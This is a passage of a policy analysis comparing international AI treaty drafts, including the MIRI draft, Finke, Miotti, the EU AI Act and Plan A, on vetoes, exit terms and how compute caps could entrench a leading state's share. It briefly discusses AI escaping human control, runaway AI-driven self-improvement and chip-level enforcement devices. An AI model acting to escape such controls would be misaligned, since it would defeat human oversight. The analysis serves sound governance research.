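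The treaty has no end date. A party may leave, with 12 months' notice, if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year, it must send its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, to a place the Council approves, or permanently disable them. The chip requirement covers any group with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. After the party leaves, the others may still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

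Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the surrender of equipment goes beyond what they found in older treaties. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, it gave six months' notice and kept all its weapons, whereas a state that obeyed the MIRI draft's terms would leave without most of its AI industry.

Those terms would be hard to enforce against either founder. The draft does not suspend a Council member's vote during its notice period, so the United States could refuse to approve any destination for its chips. It would then have a duty to disable them, but it could block a finding that it had broken the treaty, because the Council needs consensus to make one. China or other states could still act, but few governments would attack American data centres to enforce a withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues concede that it is difficult to make barriers to leaving effective, and cite North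 Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger methods, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

### A veto for every party

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a similar treaty text with a different amendment rule. Under Article XIV, any party may propose an amendment to the main text, but a third of the parties must support considering it, and all of them must then accept it. If the treaty's Executive Council recommends the amendment, it takes effect unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

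If the treaty had 150 parties, a proposal would need the support of 50 before the parties formally considered it, and any single party could then defeat it. The 90-day procedure prevents a slow parliament from holding up the other parties, but a government that objects can still block the proposal.

A majority of the Council can change technical definitions and methods, which seem to include the numbers that define the compute limits. If the Council had 15 members, eight could lower the cap even if the United States and China both voted against it. Changing this majority rule would require an amendment, which any party could veto.

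The two texts therefore distribute vetoes in almost opposite ways. Under the MIRI draft, only two states can veto changes, and they can veto any change. Under the website's version, any party can veto changes to the main text, but no single party can veto changes to the limits. The website's rule for the limits probably matters more than its rule for the main text, because the parties would need to revise the limits far more often. It might also stop a leading state from joining, as the majority rule on seabed mining helped to keep the United States out of the law of the sea convention.

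### An agreement that ends by default

Finke would give the agreement an end date. He imagines 33 parties, China and the members of NATO, agreeing to cap training compute. During the first five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, which would have to cover preparation for AI that escapes human control, for catastrophic misuse and for severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

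Under the MIRI draft, a government that rejects every proposal keeps the cap in force, whereas under Finke's plan it would end the cap. The parties that still wanted limits in the fifth year would have to offer something to those that did not, and the state with the most to gain from unrestricted development could ask for the most.

Finke's plan seems to require all parties to agree on the conditions, so even a small NATO member could block them. As an alternative, he suggests that the treaty name a smaller group of signatories whose agreement would be enough. This would make a deal easier, but negotiators would have to decide at the start which states would still matter five years later.

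A party could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events made it necessary. Finke includes this right mainly because a state outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up. He would omit it if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He also assumes that the parties could not shut down one another's chips, so a state that broke the agreement would mainly damage its reputation. Leaving would therefore harm a state much less than under the MIRI draft.

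Finke also considers ending the limits only after governments have created a joint AI project, one of the possible conditions that Scher and colleagues list. He warns that if a particular state had to belong to the project before the agreement could end, that state would have considerable influence over keeping the agreement in force. It could preserve the limits by not joining. Negotiators might write such a condition to make sure a leading power took part, without intending to give it a veto.

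### An early proposal for a compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same 10^24 FLOP limit two years before the MIRI draft. States would also have to regulate any system above 10^21 FLOP. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the limits, and an international agency would later adjust them. The agency could lift the main limit if it had compelling evidence that it could safely build and use human-level AI and superintelligence.

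The text leaves open who would control that agency. It only commits the parties to negotiate in good faith on creating one, and it sets no voting rule. It also has no article on amendment, so the general law of treaties would apply until the agency existed. Under that law, a lower cap would bind only the states that accepted it, and the others could continue to train models up to the old cap.

Miotti's draft makes no exception for old models. It prohibits developing, possessing or using systems above the limit, so governments would have had to ban dozens of existing models if the treaty had taken effect in 2025. This rule would remove more of a leader's advantage than the MIRI draft would, but it would be harder to enforce because people can copy a downloaded model and hide it.

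The draft contains a savings clause in Article XI. States may regulate AI by criteria other than compute, such as test performance, and may set additional rules for systems below the limit, so the treaty is a minimum standard. A party may leave on six months' notice by citing extraordinary events, the same grounds as in the MIRI draft.

### Two European texts

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign. China took no part in the negotiations. The convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies use AI, but it does not limit the training of AI models.

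Under Article 28 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, an amendment takes effect only after the Council's Committee of Ministers approves it and every party then accepts it. The United States is not a member of the Council and would have no vote in the Committee, but as a party it could still block an amendment by not accepting it.

Under Article 3, a party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that it respects international law. The article also excludes national defence entirely, along with most research on systems that are not yet available for use. These exemptions have no cut-off date and are hard to remove, because a single party can block an amendment that would narrow them. They apply to every party, but they most benefit states with large military and intelligence programmes. A party can leave the convention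 on three months' notice.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. This threshold is ten times as high as the caps that Miotti and MIRI propose, and crossing it triggers these duties instead of a ban.

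The European Commission can change this threshold as technology develops. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. An objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments, so no single country can stop a change. The Parliament or the Council can also take this power away from the Commission.

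The AI Act gives developers that put a general-purpose model on the European market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act is more lenient towards older high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Those already on the market when the rules for them start to apply must comply only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change. The Act does not cover military or national security uses.

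EU lawmakers let the Commission revise the AI Act's compute threshold, but this is weak evidence that the United States and China would let officials lower a cap on their most valuable technology without their consent. EU members had accepted majority voting and a common court long before they wrote the AI Act.

### The rules side by side

| Text | Who can change the limits | Default outcome | Exit terms | Exemptions |
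|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | The technical body, if neither the United States nor China vetoes the change | The cap continues; emergency changes lapse after 30 days | 12 months' notice and surrender or disabling of chips | Use of models from before the treaty; approved safe projects |
| If Anyone Builds It | Apparently a majority of the Council; all parties for the main text | The existing text continues | Not part of Article XIV | Not part of Article XIV |
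| Finke | The parties together, or a named group | The agreement ends after five years | Four months' notice | Use of existing systems probably stays unrestricted |
| Miotti | A future agency with no voting rule yet | The cap continues | Six months' notice | None for old models; additional national rules allowed |
| Council of Europe convention | It has no training limits; all parties must accept an amendment | The existing text continues | Three months' notice | National security, defence and most research |
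| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | The Commission's change takes effect | A state would have to leave the EU | Two extra years for older general-purpose models; military and security uses |

None of these texts has a formula that changes its limits automatically, like the one Intelsat used for votes. A treaty could divide its cap by three every year, to match the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, unless the Council agreed to keep it higher. Either government could then veto looser limits. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, close to the level at which the MIRI draft now begins to require approval. Negotiators would have to agree on the rate before signing, when they would know least about how fast methods would improve under the treaty.

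## Would a state that lost its AI lead be able to hold an agreement in its favour?

None of these drafts gives one state a larger allowance of training compute than another. But negotiators could divide a total allowance between states, as the naval powers divided battleship tonnage, and a leading state might refuse to sign without the larger share. An invented example shows what could happen to that share once the state's lead was in doubt.

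### A share based on a disputed lead

Suppose states A and B agree to use no more than 8 units of training compute a year between them. A gets 5 and B gets 3, because A has better models when they sign. Four years later, B says it has caught up and asks to change the split to 4 units each, citing a set of tests on which the two countries' best models score the same. A cites another set, which puts B seven months behind. Both sets of results are genuine. In May 2026, CAISI's tests and DeepSeek's own figures differed almost as much over one Chinese model.

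If a new division needs both states' consent, A can keep the 5:3 division by refusing, without having to prove that its tests are better. Suppose instead that equal shares replace the division unless both states confirm that the gap still exists. B can then gain a unit by refusing to confirm the gap, also without having to prove anything.

| What happens if A and B disagree | If B has really caught up | If B is really seven months behind |
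|---|---|---|
| 5:3 continues | A keeps a larger share than its position now justifies | The shares still fit the original bargain |
| Each gets 4 | The shares fit the new position | B gains a unit without having caught up |

When the states dispute the measure, the default outcome therefore determines the shares, whichever state is right about the models. An outsider could not be certain whether A had entrenched an old advantage, because the test for entrenchment requires a loss of relative power, and A and B disagree about whether A has lost any.

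### What it would cost to leave

B could also threaten to leave. As with the cod treaty, the threat would reduce what A could demand for its consent only if B could bear the consequences of leaving. If B had to give up most of its AI chips on leaving, as under the MIRI draft, it would stay, and A could demand more. If B could leave on four months' notice and keep its chips, A would have to settle for less.

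Short notice is less useful to B if A has many more chips. Suppose A could train with 20 units a year without a treaty, and B with 8. Ending the treaty would cut B's share of their combined training compute from 37.5 percent to about 29 percent. If any disagreement about the gap ended all the limits, B would therefore have reason to confirm a gap it did not believe existed.

One published plan contains a default that resembles the 5:3 division. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on Plan A, in which the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI scenarios, proposes a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Both countries would keep building data centres, but each would put the new ones where the other could destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the plan's authors, explains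 that if the deal collapsed, both sides would lose those data centres and fall back on chips in "cold storage". The sizes of the two reserves would reflect the balance of power before the deal.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research organisation Forethought, describes a 2040 in which the United States would have 35 percent of the world's AI compute, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent. The United States would hold 80 percent of the reserves, China 8 percent and everyone else 12 percent. If the deal collapsed, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

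The American advantage at signing would thus return by default, without a vote, however much China had grown since. China would also lose more if the agreement collapsed, which would give the United States an edge in any dispute before then. The plan's stated reason for the reserves is instead that both sides could return to a position they had already accepted. Forethought adds that China would keep the algorithms it had learned and probably the latest chip technology, so the old balance would return only in part.

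Forethought also doubts that either side would carry out the destruction. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to sacrifice its own data centres to punish it, and would then hold a smaller share of what remained. The old ratio would therefore protect the United States even if it cheated.

### Why the old pattern might recur

No AI agreement has had to survive a change in which country leads in AI, so any forecast relies partly on older treaties. But the motive that Ikenberry found in victorious powers is already visible. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from an American AI company, argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China and have "only a limited period of time to set the conditions of the competition". The paper is about competition in general, but a government that agreed with it would have the same reason to fix a treaty's terms early.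 Forethought supports much of Plan A but wants versions that do more to maintain today's balance between the United States and China.

A veto would let a founding state hold an AI treaty in its favour, as it has at the IMF. New technology could make the old terms even harder to escape. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes secure devices, built into AI chips, that could block any use that broke agreed rules. If such devices held B to 3 units and could accept new rules only with both states' approval, A could keep the old division in force without relying on B's promises or its fear of sanctions.

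The same report notes that nothing comparable to the devices would stop a country with its own chip factories from making chips without them. A would therefore have much more control over B if B had to import its chips than if B made its own. Governments would also have to keep renegotiating which chips needed the devices, and would need some form of consensus each time.

Exemptions for existing models would also help A, for a time that depends on how fast training methods improve. Suppose A already has a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the treaty limits new ones to 10^24. If methods become 6 times as efficient each year, B could match A's old model within the limit after about 2.6 years. If they become 3 times as efficient each year, B would need about 4.2 years. If a research ban meant to keep everyone safe slowed the improvement to 1.5 times a year, it would also prolong A's lead, because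 B would then need more than 11 years.

A testing body that could change its methods only by consensus would favour whichever state did better on the existing tests. If those tests concentrated on subjects in which A's companies specialised, A could refuse to replace them. But once both countries' models scored close to 100 percent, the tests would show no gap even if A was well ahead on harder work, and B would then refuse new tests instead.

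### Whether the treaty would last long enough

AI may change too quickly for a veto to matter for long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, this source runs out as the gap closes, so a follower that kept going would need 12 months to catch up. The leader would have roughly that long to detect the cheating and respond.

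Compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret project could catch up faster each year. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months to catch up. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 32, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start.

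These dates come from assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario, so they are not forecasts. Still, a veto over shares would be worth little in a treaty that lasted 19 months. Even the fast procedure for amending ship safety rules usually takes about two years, and the United States delayed the IMF reform for five.

Gan also finds that agreements are harder to sustain between similar rivals. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A would therefore find B hardest to police when B was catching up, which is also when A would most need the old ratio.

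Gan's follower cheats to overtake a leader that has stopped, whereas B wants one more unit a year. B probably couldn't hide enough chips to get that extra unit if the treaty covered most of the world's compute. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, report that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. If the 8 permitted units were all the compute in the world, that share would be 0.04 units.

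The result changes if the treaty allows much less training than the world's chips could do. If the 8 units were only 5 percent of all compute, and the rest ran existing models, 0.5 percent of the total would be 0.8 units, almost as much as B was asking for. A stricter limit makes cheating more attractive relative to renegotiation. The same author estimates that Plan A carries around a 20 percent risk of a secret project overtaking the official ones, or being on course to, and about a 50 percent risk of the deal breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years.

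### Who the limits would hold back

The state with the most compute loses the most under a compute limit, so it may have little of its old advantage left to protect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and an AI system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war, and the two countries sign an agreement under which inspectors mostly monitor the United States. Scher and colleagues also list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal.

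Without a treaty, A in the example could train with 20 units and B with 8. The treaty's 5:3 division cuts A's share of their combined training from 71 to 62.5 percent, so it helps B compared with having no agreement, as the naval ratio helped Japan. But A still gets more than it would under equal shares, which is the comparison that matters when B asks for a revision.

If every state had the same cap, A would have no larger share to defend, and the veto might be more useful to B. A would have idle chips and a reason to seek looser limits, which B could refuse. Russia was in a similar position to B when it refused to amend the ABM Treaty. The United States then left the treaty, and A might also leave unless that meant giving up its chips.

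A and B might also use their vetoes mainly against other states. Suppose a third state, C, builds a strong AI industry and asks for 2 of the 8 units. A and B could disagree about their own 5:3 split and still agree to give C nothing. A could accept equal shares in return for B's promise to keep blocking C. This deal would protect the founders as a group, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does.

C would have some leverage, because limiting two countries does little good if others can overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, the next closest country would probably catch up with the United States and China within a couple of years. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, asks whether the United States or China would let countries like C cast the deciding vote, and argues that any procedure acceptable to one would tend to be unacceptable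 to the other. Plan A leaves such disputes to bargaining, so current power would settle most questions inside the deal, while the cold-storage reserves would still reflect the balance at signing.

### If the leader never falls behind

A veto preserves an old advantage only if the leader loses its lead, and some writers doubt that this will happen. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes how a small early lead in AI might compound into a much larger one, since capable systems could help build better ones. The report on hardware guarantees argues more narrowly that states with many chips should stay ahead, because more efficient training methods help them build better models while letting states with few chips catch up only to old ones.

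*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) takes the opposite view. It reports that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China but had not gained a lasting lead in capability, which it attributes partly to rapid gains in efficiency. Estimates from 2026 put the gap at between two and nine months, which shows that China has stayed close so far. But most of them compare models from before AI systems could do much of the research themselves, so they do not settle whether a lead would last once AI systems can.

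If A's lead did keep growing, A would have little need of old treaty terms, and B would be the one worrying about whether A kept to them. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that a lagging state may accept limits in return for a share of AI's benefits, then be unable to enforce that promise against a much stronger partner. The article proposes that states design their AI agents to refuse any instruction that would break a treaty. This could make a promise to share benefits almost irrevocable. It could do the same for a 5:3 division, because B's own AI agents would refuse to help B exceed 3 units.

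A change of leader would also affect which state wanted a deal. One of Plan A's authors, replying to the critique, wrote that the party falling behind generally has more reason to want one. So B might accept 5:3 at the start but not want to keep it once it led, while A might value the treaty only after losing its lead.

### When a rigid limit is worth having

Many supporters of an AI agreement would want its limits to be hard to relax, regardless of who gained from them. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. If looser limits carried a risk of that size, a unit of compute for B would hardly matter in comparison. A's selfish interest in the old text might even be useful, because companies in both countries would keep lobbying for more compute and A would have its own reason to resist them.

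This is a good argument against raising the total, but it does not justify every refusal. Suppose A has 5 units and B has 3. If B asks for 5 while A keeps 5, the total would rise from 8 to 10, and A could reasonably object on safety grounds. If B asks for 4 units each, the total would stay at 8, and A would need another reason to refuse.

A might have an argument for keeping the shares unequal. In Gan's model, giving B as much compute as A would shorten the time A has to respond to cheating, so equal shares might make the agreement less stable. Forethought raises a related concern that the danger grows with the number of projects able to make a sudden leap. But these arguments support unequal shares without showing that A should have the larger one, and a 3:5 split might work as well as 5:3. A and B could also address the problem by paying for more monitoring.

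A limit that is hard to change can also be unsafe. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a* puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent if governments carry out the ten-year plan well, 50 percent under a crude slowdown that relies on strict compute caps and makes no exception for safety research, and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but that person supports slowing down and still thinks a badly designed pause could do harm. A veto that stops the parties from loosening a cap can also stop them from correcting it, or from lowering it as training methods improve.

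Safety can also serve as a pretext. Finke warns that someone may work to keep the limits after AI development has become safe. If the parties agreed to relax them only after a period without serious AI incidents, a state that wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident. A council of experts would be harder to manipulate, but Finke expects governments to disagree with it about which risks matter most.

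These problems suggest different rules for tightening and loosening. Forethought favours limiting the construction of data centres at first, because governments could allow more later but would find it very hard to destroy expensive ones already built. By the same reasoning, a treaty could let a technical body lower the total but require both states' consent to raise it. Lowering it from 8 to 6 would give A 3.75 units and B 2.25, which keeps the ratio the same, but a lower total would still help whichever state has the better training methods.

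### Two ways to separate the limit from the shares

No published AI draft combines a rigid total with shares designed to change, but older treaties suggest how one could. In one design, the total of 8 has no end date and can rise only if both states consent, while the 5:3 division expires after four years. If A and B cannot agree on a new division, each gets 4. In the example, B could then refuse to renew the old shares and take its fourth unit without changing the safety limit or settling the argument about tests.

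A would foresee this when it signed and might ask for 5.5 units during the first four years. B might accept, because the larger concession would be temporary. The greater danger is that A leaves when the old shares expire, ending the safety limit too. If A still has chips for 20 units and B for 8, A can credibly threaten to leave, and B may agree to another four years of 5:3 to keep the limit. The threat is much weaker if A has lost its lead in chips as well as in models.

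Drafters could make A's threat less credible by penalising exit. Daßler and colleagues suggest keeping both declining and rising powers in international organisations through special exit penalties for powerful members, along with privileges such as special vetoes. In the example, an exit penalty would protect the total but not A's old share, provided that equal shares remained the default. A special veto over the shares would bring back the old problem.

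The other design adjusts the shares every year by formula, as Intelsat did. Test scores would be a poor basis for the formula, because A and B already disagree about them. Chips in declared data centres would be a better one, because inspectors can count them more reliably. Suppose A has 500,000 such chips at signing and B has 300,000, which gives the 5:3 division. Four years later A has 700,000 and B has 630,000. The formula then gives A about 4.2 units and B about 3.8, without a vote or a dispute over whose models are better.

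But this formula would reward both states for building chips. If each doubled its stock, the shares would stay the same, but both would have twice as much compute ready for a race if the treaty collapsed. Forethought cites Plan A's estimate that every tenfold increase in compute would make a runaway improvement of AI by AI about five times as fast. A formula based on chips could therefore keep the shares up to date while making a breakdown more dangerous. The parties could prevent this by limiting chips as well, but would then have to divide that limit between them.
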